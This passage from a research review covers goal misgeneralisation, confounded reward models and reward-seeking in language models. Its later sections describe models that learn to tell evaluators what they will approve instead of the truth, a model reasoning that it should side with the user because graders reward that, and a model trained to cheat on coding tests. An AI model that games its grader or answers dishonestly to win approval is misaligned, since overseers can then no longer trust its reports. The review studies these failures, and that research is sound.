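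The robot can't learn about lava from any of these questions if the training environment has none, because its behaviour under either reward would involve no lava. One remedy is to change the environment, as an experimenter does when choosing mazes for a subject. Another is to inspect the reward directly. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) do this in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* with a self-driving car whose training data show dogs on the road only with their owners. The car may have learned to stop for people with dogs, but not for a dog alone.

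A tester picks a familiar scene, such as a person walking a dog, and the program shows how much each feature contributes to a candidate reward. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester can see the fault without waiting for a stray dog to appear. The program then shows another candidate reward's explanation, and the tester says which is closer to the right reasoning. If the explanations were random, each comparison would halve the set of candidates on average, so seven would remove about 99% of them.

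The table gives the average true reward in five test environments. The first column of results is for rewards learned only from rankings of trajectories. The next two are for rewards learned from both rankings and comparisons of explanations.

| Environment | Rankings only | Plus gradients | Plus saliency maps | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
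| Stopping for dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

A gradient shows the direction and size of a feature's effect on the reward, while the saliency maps show only the size. A tester could use the maps to confirm that dogs matter but not to tell whether the car should avoid them, and in that environment the maps were worse than no explanation. More rankings couldn't replace the explanations, because accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 trajectories for the simple rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks.

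The gradient reveals a weight on lava even though the training data contain no lava. But this works only if "lava" is one of the reward's inputs. A tester would find it much harder to spot a missing weight in a reward that takes raw pixels.

### Calling an expert

An agent could also ask for help only when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training. Agents trained this way tend to run past the coin when it is somewhere else, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found. Trinh and colleagues let their agent hand over single moves to an expert, another agent trained with the coin in random places.

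Help from an expert improved the results, even when the agent rarely asked for it. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which move to make usually asked too late. It ran past the coin with no sign of uncertainty and called the expert only after reaching the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Using a detector of unusual game images and internal states to decide when to ask worked about as well as asking at random.

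To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels themselves to train two rules for when to ask for help. Both did far better than any of the other methods. The rule based on the game image triggered a request 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The rule based only on the agent's internal state triggered one 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent was never uncertain about whether to pursue the coin or the wall, and no measure of its uncertainty could have shown that it was about to go wrong.

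Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, looked for a better rule for when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. They compared 23 methods across 19 environments, with a penalty for each step the expert took. No method was consistently the best, and all performed much worse than the best possible rule. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simplicity of the rules the methods could learn.

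### Thinking of the right candidate

Methods that reason about candidate rewards work only if the intended reward is among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with every possible set of weights on known features, and the flight assistant already has a feature for overnight legs. An agent that has learned to run to the right in CoinRun has no list of candidate rewards, so a person or a program must propose the coin as a goal before anyone can ask about it.

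Stuart Armstrong proposes that the learner generate several rewards that fit its data, without being told which features matter. Training several models isn't enough, since they may all learn the same easy distinction, such as white versus brown in photographs of huskies and lions. Some earlier methods for classifiers therefore train models to agree on the labelled examples while penalising them for making similar predictions on new, unlabelled ones.

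Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the game *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE. After training with the coin at the far right, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no rewards. ACE compared images from those levels with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then look at an image typical of each and pick the intended one, which takes a single bit of information. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

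| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Standard training raised that rate by less than four percentage points, perhaps just by teaching the agent to avoid monsters and holes. The agent with the chosen reward did much better, and it turned back for coins it had passed. Averaging the two candidate rewards gave a smaller improvement but needed no human help.

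Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than the right reward, because the agent with the chosen candidate also trained for 100,000 steps in levels of the new kind. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, it's hard to know whether these failures came from a faulty reward or a lack of skill. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it found the two candidates, or whether it would find the right one in a task with less obvious alternatives.

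The method also needs some experience of the new situation. The agent didn't need to know the rewards in the 50 levels it explored, but it had to see the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end.

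## Which goal does an agent learn when its training fits several?

If the training data fit two goals equally well, good performance in training can't show which one an agent has learned. Friedl and colleagues state this as a lemma about training methods. They call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. If a method is indifferent between all agents that act optimally in training, and the training environment is ambiguous between the intended reward and a substantially divergent one, the method may return an agent that shows goal misgeneralisation.

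The proof constructs such an agent. For example, suppose a mouse always takes the best route to the corner in every possible maze, including mazes it never meets in training. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, this mouse scores perfectly, and an indifferent method may return it. When the cheese is moved, the mouse still runs to the corner.

The lemma shows only that this can happen. Real training methods start from a particular kind of neural network and adjust it in small steps, which makes some solutions easier to find than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. When several goals fit the data, inductive biases and chance determine which one the agent learns.

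Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to agents that learn from human judgement. Suppose a model learns to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels the training data without error. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well, but they give different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn to predict them, the second goal fits the labels better. Under some conditions on the environment, every agent that is optimal in training then gives the engineer's answer instead of the honest one.

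### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, including the CoinRun agents that run past the coin when it isn't at the far right. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it more often helped further. Results were less encouraging in the maze, where they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner instead of always in the corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until this region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

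An agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended reward only imperfectly in training. In another task, the agent got a reward for opening chests and needed one key for each chest. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that let them succeed more often. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about food and love.

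An agent that misses the coin could also be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal. To separate the two failures, the researchers calculated how likely it was that an agent's path through a small grid came from heading for some square rather than from following a rule with no goal behind it. The probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was above 99.9% for one that went to the goal's old position, and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting square changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

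It is also hard to say exactly what the CoinRun agent had learned. Its goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the agent's network has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

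### Colour, shape and luck

In the CoinRun levels, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested a choice between two features of an object, its colour and its shape. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way. The agent seems to have preferred colour to shape.

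In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

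The way a computer stores colour explains these choices. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it takes the gem. If the line is green, the same agent can detect both objects and may take the line because it has the shape of the training target. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect the green line, so it takes the gem. Both grids work equally well for finding yellow lines in training, so which one an agent uses is arbitrary.

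This accounts for much of the behaviour but not all of it. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who tests a few training runs could easily miss such an agent, and the results from one run may not hold for the next.

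### Predicting a goal from the training history

Brown and Young looked for regularities across 298 agents, which they trained in small mazes to reach an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others on one goal and then another. Some mazes also contained a distracting object that had no effect on the reward. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

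The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent picks one over the other. They fitted an agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time.

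Among the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow line. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. For some agents, such as one trained on a red diamond, colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young used a different network and different images from Langosco and colleagues, so the two results give little support to any general rule about colour and shape.

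Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without looking inside the network. They call the method latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. When an object is alone in a maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability

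P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model then simulates training by changing the feature values in small steps to increase

P + τ × (entropy of P)

The entropy term accounts for real agents pursuing their goals imperfectly. The slope of this expression with respect to v is (1 − τv) × P × (1 − P), so simulated training stops when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, so v ends at 1.43 and P at 81%.

Features gain value at different fitted rates, 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, and training on one feature also slightly changes the values of others. The table applies these fitted numbers to three training histories. For simplicity, every value starts at zero (in the fitted model they start negative) and each stage runs until the values stop changing.

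| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 0.60 because it is red. The second stage only has to add the missing 0.83, and part of that goes to the color red. The cross shape therefore ends up with much less value than it would have had without the earlier training. Diamonds keep nearly all their value because the second stage contains none. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

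The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 88% or 79% of pairs, depending on how the researchers counted episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the preferences of agents with two. Ignoring the first stage made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse.

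That much foresight is useful, but it covers only one kind of network in one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found variation between seeds. This suggests that Brown and Young's model is better at describing what a training history usually produces than what a particular agent will do. The model also requires a list of the relevant features in advance, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but much harder for the goals of a system that works with text or code.

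### Average return and worst-case regret

A developer can also try to change the training so that the proxy stops working. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two objectives for this. The standard objective is to maximise the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where an adversary chooses the levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return.

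Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner loses nothing in the other 99%. It can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best. Training rarely finds an optimal policy, and a developer might well accept a shortfall of 0.01. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing, the same mouse's average return can be up to 1 below the best.

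Their first theorem generalises this. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training, β their share in deployment and ε the shortfall that training tolerates. If α is no larger than ε, there is a policy that

- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and
- falls more than β × C short of the best intended return in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level. If several policies are optimal for the proxy in a distinguishing level, it uses one that loses more than C of the intended return there. In the non-distinguishing levels, this policy is by definition also optimal for the intended reward. Its training loss therefore comes only from the distinguishing levels, which are a share α of the training levels, and can't exceed α. In deployment, the distinguishing levels are a share β of the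 levels, and the policy loses more than C in each of them.

The theorem extends the lemma of Friedl and colleagues to environments that are only nearly ambiguous. The one maze in a million that puts an environment outside their lemma hardly affects a training method that tolerates a shortfall of more than 0.000001. Like the lemma, the theorem shows only that training could return a bad policy, not how likely that is.

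The second theorem covers policies whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. Any such policy comes within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever mix of levels it meets there. The proof is a short chain:

regret in deployment ≤ worst-case regret ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + ε = ε

The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so regret there can't exceed the worst case. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can do the best thing in every level, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret zero.

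In the corridor with the cheese on square 7, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0.81. This reduces the average-return objective by 0.0081 if such levels make up 1% of training, and by almost nothing if they make up one in a million. Under the worst-case objective, the penalty is the full 0.81 however rare these levels are.

The comparison makes the second objective look a little better than it should, because the same ε is a much stricter requirement there. An agent with an average shortfall of 0.01 can fail completely in one level out of a hundred, while an agent with a worst-case regret of 0.01 loses no more than that in any level. An agent that meets the stricter requirement will behave well in deployment almost by definition, so the main question is whether training can produce one.

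Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. If the adversary finds levels that are close to the worst but not the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap. If the policy can't see the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret. For example, a mouse that can't tell which of two passages hides the cheese will sometimes choose wrongly, whatever its goal. The guarantee has to allow for this regret.

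An adversary that minimised return instead of maximising regret would be less useful. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets a return of zero. The adversary could always pick that maze, so every policy would have a worst-case return of zero, and training would not favour going to the cheese over going to the corner. An adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose such a maze, because regret there is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising worst-case return can lead to goal misgeneralisation when the best achievable return in some levels is low.

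### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three maze tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent on levels from a generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels.

For the average-return objective, they used domain randomisation, which draws new training levels at random from a fixed distribution. The table shows roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels for this method to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

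| Task | Intended reward | Proxy | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and collected plenty of proxy reward in distinguishing levels, so they hadn't failed to learn altogether. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a safe rule of thumb. In the dish task, training for much longer made random sampling only slightly more robust.

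No practical method can search all levels for the worst ones, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two approximations. One, robust prioritised level replay, keeps a store of levels. It repeatedly draws new levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the store. Suppose the store holds 100 levels and 1% of new levels are distinguishing. Then 10,000 draws will include about 100 distinguishing levels, enough to fill the store. If only one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the same number of draws will probably include none.

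The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited levels if the agent's regret on them is high. Once it has found one useful level, it can produce many similar ones.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's recent average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also solved each level with a graph algorithm, which gives the true maximum but works only for simple tasks like these.

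In the corner task, every regret-based method avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with the practical estimate was the weakest combination overall. Failure also varied in degree. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, the mouse could find it in more positions with better methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels.

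The exception was the keys task, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than random sampling. Suppose a level has three chests and an agent that focuses on collecting keys opens only one of them on every attempt. Its best return equals its average, so its estimated regret is zero even though it could have opened two more. A higher return would reveal the regret, but an agent is much less likely to open several scarce chests by accident than a mouse is to stumble on cheese. The adversary therefore chooses the wrong levels, and ACCEL's greater freedom to edit levels seems to have made this worse.

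### Better ways to find the right levels

Since then, several papers have tried to improve how such methods choose training levels, mostly so that agents learn faster or solve a wider range of tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses regret but aims to estimate it better. Earlier methods trained a second agent to find out what performance is possible, rather than relying on the first agent's own record. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one of these methods needs a lot of computation because it finds a near-optimal policy separately for each level it scores.

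Other methods replace regret altogether. *PACE* (2026) argues that regret measures what an agent could learn in theory, and so tends to favour levels that are currently too hard for it. Its method instead makes a trial update to the agent's network and scores the level by the resulting change. The objection seems less serious for goal misgeneralisation, because levels that distinguish between goals needn't be hard. For example, a mouse that can reach the corner could reach square 7 just as easily.

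*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a score called learnability. If an agent succeeds in a level with probability p, the score is

p × (1 − p)

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time. Favouring these levels often helps agents learn, but it could be a poor way to expose a wrong goal. A level where the mouse runs to the corner and gets the cheese in 1% of attempts scores 0.0099, and one where it never gets the cheese scores zero, although its true regret is then as high as it can be. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* makes the same criticism about hard levels that an agent could solve but doesn't yet. The practical regret estimate has the same problem, since it is also zero for a level where the mouse has never found the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that learnability had not been studied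 as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

They expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing rare levels that expose a wrong goal. Their results give this some support, since stronger adversaries usually did better. But the agent also becomes more capable, and if the adversary still misses those levels, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

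### When the right levels or the right reward are missing

All this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the training method can reach distinguishing levels. Level replay can't find any if the training distribution contains none. ACCEL also failed when its edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The developer still had to provide a set of edits that could produce such levels. That is easy in a maze, where an edit can move the cheese, but harder if the important difference is something no one has thought to vary or a simulator can't represent.

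The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If it isn't, as with the robot whose written reward omitted lava, an adversary would make things worse. It looks for levels where the agent falls short according to the written reward, so it could choose one where the agent is behaving well and the reward is wrong. Training on that level would teach the agent the wrong behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels, which would let the agent plan cautiously and ask the designer questions, as it can with inverse reward design.

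Even if both assumptions hold, an agent might learn to pursue whatever earns reward, and seek cheese only because training rewards it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesises that training on graded outcomes pushes models towards this goal, because following the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function. Moving the cheese exposes a mouse that wants the corner but not one that wants reward, since that mouse follows the cheese wherever it goes. Its regret is zero in every training level, so the adversary can't find one where it does badly. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in levels where the grader's reward differs from the intended one, and there training reinforces following the grader.

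## How does the problem appear in reward models and language models?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so chatbot developers usually train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Confounded rewards can cause problems at both stages. The reward model may learn to give high scores to something that merely accompanies good answers, and the chatbot may learn to pursue approval instead of what its developers want.

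### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe how a reward model usually learns from these choices. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for the whole procedure.) A language model reads the question and one answer and turns them into a long list of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, r. The standard method assumes that

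P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose correct answers in the data are always 100 words longer than wrong ones, because a proper explanation takes space. The three rewards in this table then fit the data equally well.

| Points for being correct | Points per 100 words | Correct answer's lead in the data | Its lead if the wrong answer were 100 words longer |
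|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three predict that people will choose the correct answer 88% of the time. New comparisons of the same kind would reveal no difference between them, but a chatbot trained on the third would learn to pad its answers.

A few comparisons between short correct answers and long wrong ones would separate the three rewards, but the difference is easy to miss. If such pairs make up 1% of the data, the third reward puts only that 1% in the wrong order. The standard reward model that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with people on only 71% of comparisons between chatbot answers, so one more percentage point of errors would be hard to notice.

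### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this failure. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used a known reward function in place of a human judge so that they could check the results against it.

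Tien and colleagues produced good and bad attempts by adding different amounts of noise to a skilled policy. They used the true reward to label which attempt was better in each of 52,326 pairs, then trained a network to learn a reward from these labels. The network ranked 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
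|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward. Policy training had therefore worked, and the learned reward was at fault.

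In the feeding task, for example, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front. If y is the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the mouth, the rewards −|y| and −y are equal whenever y is positive. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, y is −10, so the first reward is −10 and the second is +10. The network had learned something like the second, so it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the patient's head than to one in the mouth.

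In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the movements, but the network's inputs also included the angles and speeds of the joints. The network had learned a positive weight on one of these speeds. Removing all the irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically, and the policy got worse almost linearly with the number left in. Accuracy on new comparisons barely changed, so it was a poor sign of the problem. Across the experiments, some networks with over 99% accuracy still led to bad policies.

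Tien and colleagues found that missing information and mistakes in the stated preferences can also make the failure worse. If a judge cares about something that isn't in the network's input, the network has to rely on input features that occur alongside it.

Here the reward itself is wrong, whereas in the CoinRun failure the reward was correct throughout training and the agent still learned the wrong goal. A chatbot can have both problems, because it may misgeneralise even from a perfect reward model.

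### Asking better questions about old recordings

A developer who suspects a confounded reward could collect more varied behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the harder case where the recordings of behaviour are fixed and the developer can choose only which ones people compare.

They built six small grid tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every recorded agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, "calm the water" and "reach the goal" fit the same comparisons. An agent trained to calm the water could stand still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal had a usual position or colour in 90% of training levels but not in the test levels.

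Their method, IMPEC, arranges the recordings in a single ranking. A person compares each new recording with one near the middle of the ranking, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 100 recordings this way takes at most 573 questions and yields up to 4,950 comparisons for training. The next recording to rank is the one whose place should reveal the most about the network's weights.

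With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room. IMPEC made little difference when the agent had to fetch a key or find a door. Most of the gain came from the network settling on the wrong feature in fewer runs. Chen and colleagues ran each method only five times per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

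Sorting also magnifies human error, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong half of the ranking and create dozens of false comparisons. The experiments included few such errors. No ranking can distinguish calm water from success if no recorded agent stopped short of the goal.

### Separating quality from what accompanies it

Some methods correct for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, but a developer may not know which biases to look for. Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to remove biases without the developer having to name them. It compresses the language model's list of numbers into two parts. The first part has 128 numbers and is meant to hold whatever determines people's preferences, and the score depends only on this part. The second has 512 numbers and is meant to hold everything else.

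During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the original list from both parts, while a penalty limits how much information each part can hold. A small extra network, the adversary, learns to predict people's choices from the second part, and training changes that part to make those predictions fail.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues planted a misleading clue in the data. They added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. As a result, when only one answer in a pair had this opening, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, the opening was equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

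| Test | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with preference labels, new dialogue datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Agreement with preference labels, new maths datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Maths problems solved after training on the reward, new datasets | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy lost because of the planted opening | 11.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Score falls when a correct final answer is made wrong | 65.0% of cases | 86.1% of cases |

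The gain in maths is smaller when compared with the best earlier method, which led to 88.5% of problems being solved. CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than those of two methods designed to correct for length. The other reward models tended to give longer maths solutions lower scores, so length can be confounded with poor quality as well as good quality.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when quality can be separated from length or any other spurious factor. Suppose the data come from several groups, such as different websites. Length follows a different pattern in each group, but quality has the same distribution and people judge it in the same way. The theorem has three conditions:

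- Any event that depends on length, even partly, has a different probability in at least two groups.
- The first part of the list has the same distribution in every group.
- The first part is enough to predict people's choices as well as possible, and the quality factor contains nothing beyond what this requires.

If these conditions hold, the first part and the quality factor determine each other exactly, though their numerical values may differ.

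The proof has two steps. If the first part depended on length, some event defined by it would too. The first condition implies that this event's probability would differ between groups, which contradicts the second condition, so the first part can depend only on quality. If it gave two different levels of quality the same numbers, a coarser description of quality would be enough to predict people's choices, which contradicts the third condition.

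The first condition is very demanding. Suppose half the answers in every group are correct, and length is unrelated to correctness. The probability that an answer is either correct and long or wrong and short is then one half, however common long answers are. Groups that differ only in how many long answers they contain would therefore fail the condition. To meet it, they must also differ in how length relates to correctness.

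The theorem doesn't explain the experimental gains either, because CausalRM's training doesn't compare groups and so doesn't enforce the second condition. It is also unclear why the adversary helps. It removes from the second part anything that predicts people's choices, and the planted opening predicts them very well. This should push the opening into the first part, where it can affect the score. Yet removing the adversary made the reward model less robust to the opening.

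### Honest answers and approved answers

Better data can separate quality from length, but separating a true answer from one the evaluator believes is much harder. Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem for a model that answers questions about facts the evaluator may be unable to observe.

Let Y be such a fact, for example whether a piece of code has a bug. An answer is honest if it is the value of Y to which the model assigns the highest probability. The evaluator makes a best guess about Y, called E, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator always outputs its best prediction of E.

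Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training, meaning that for some question, the most likely value of E given what the model can see differs from the most likely value of Y. Every model that is optimal in training is then an evaluation simulator and is dishonest. For example, if an engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 90% of the time, a model that finds one earns 0.9 on average for answering "correct" and 0.1 for answering "buggy".

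Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer instead gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of all code, a model that can spot every bug and answers honestly still earns 0.9 on average.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honest answers and approved answers then always match in training, so by the lemma about goal misgeneralisation, an indifferent training method may return the evaluation simulator. Leaving out the questions that an engineer predictably gets wrong would therefore stop training from favouring the simulator, but training could still produce it.

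A developer could plant subtle bugs and use them to correct the engineer's labels. This would expose a model that predicts the engineer's unaided opinion. But a model that predicts the final label would still score perfectly, and it might behave differently wherever nobody had planted a bug. Better instruments can also make hidden facts observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers could only infer from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But like planted bugs, instruments probably can't reveal every fact that a developer might ask about.

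Theorem 5.2 applies only to training methods that choose between models by their behaviour. A method that could read a model's beliefs from its internal workings might reward honesty directly, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods. The theorem also doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator. Both results assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true for a very advanced system.

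### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which of two such goals a real language model had learned. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They use "grader" to mean whatever process scores the model's work.

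When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, following one looks the same as following the other. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about them. They wrote articles and textbook passages presenting it as fact that the grader prefers one style of code, such as compact "list comprehensions", while the developers prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured

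grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developers prefer them

A single copy of the model would not be enough, since it might write more comprehensions just because its documents often mentioned them. Using two copies cancels this effect. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe them, or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

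To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please the user, the grader or the developers. On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favoured the party the model was trained to please. They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

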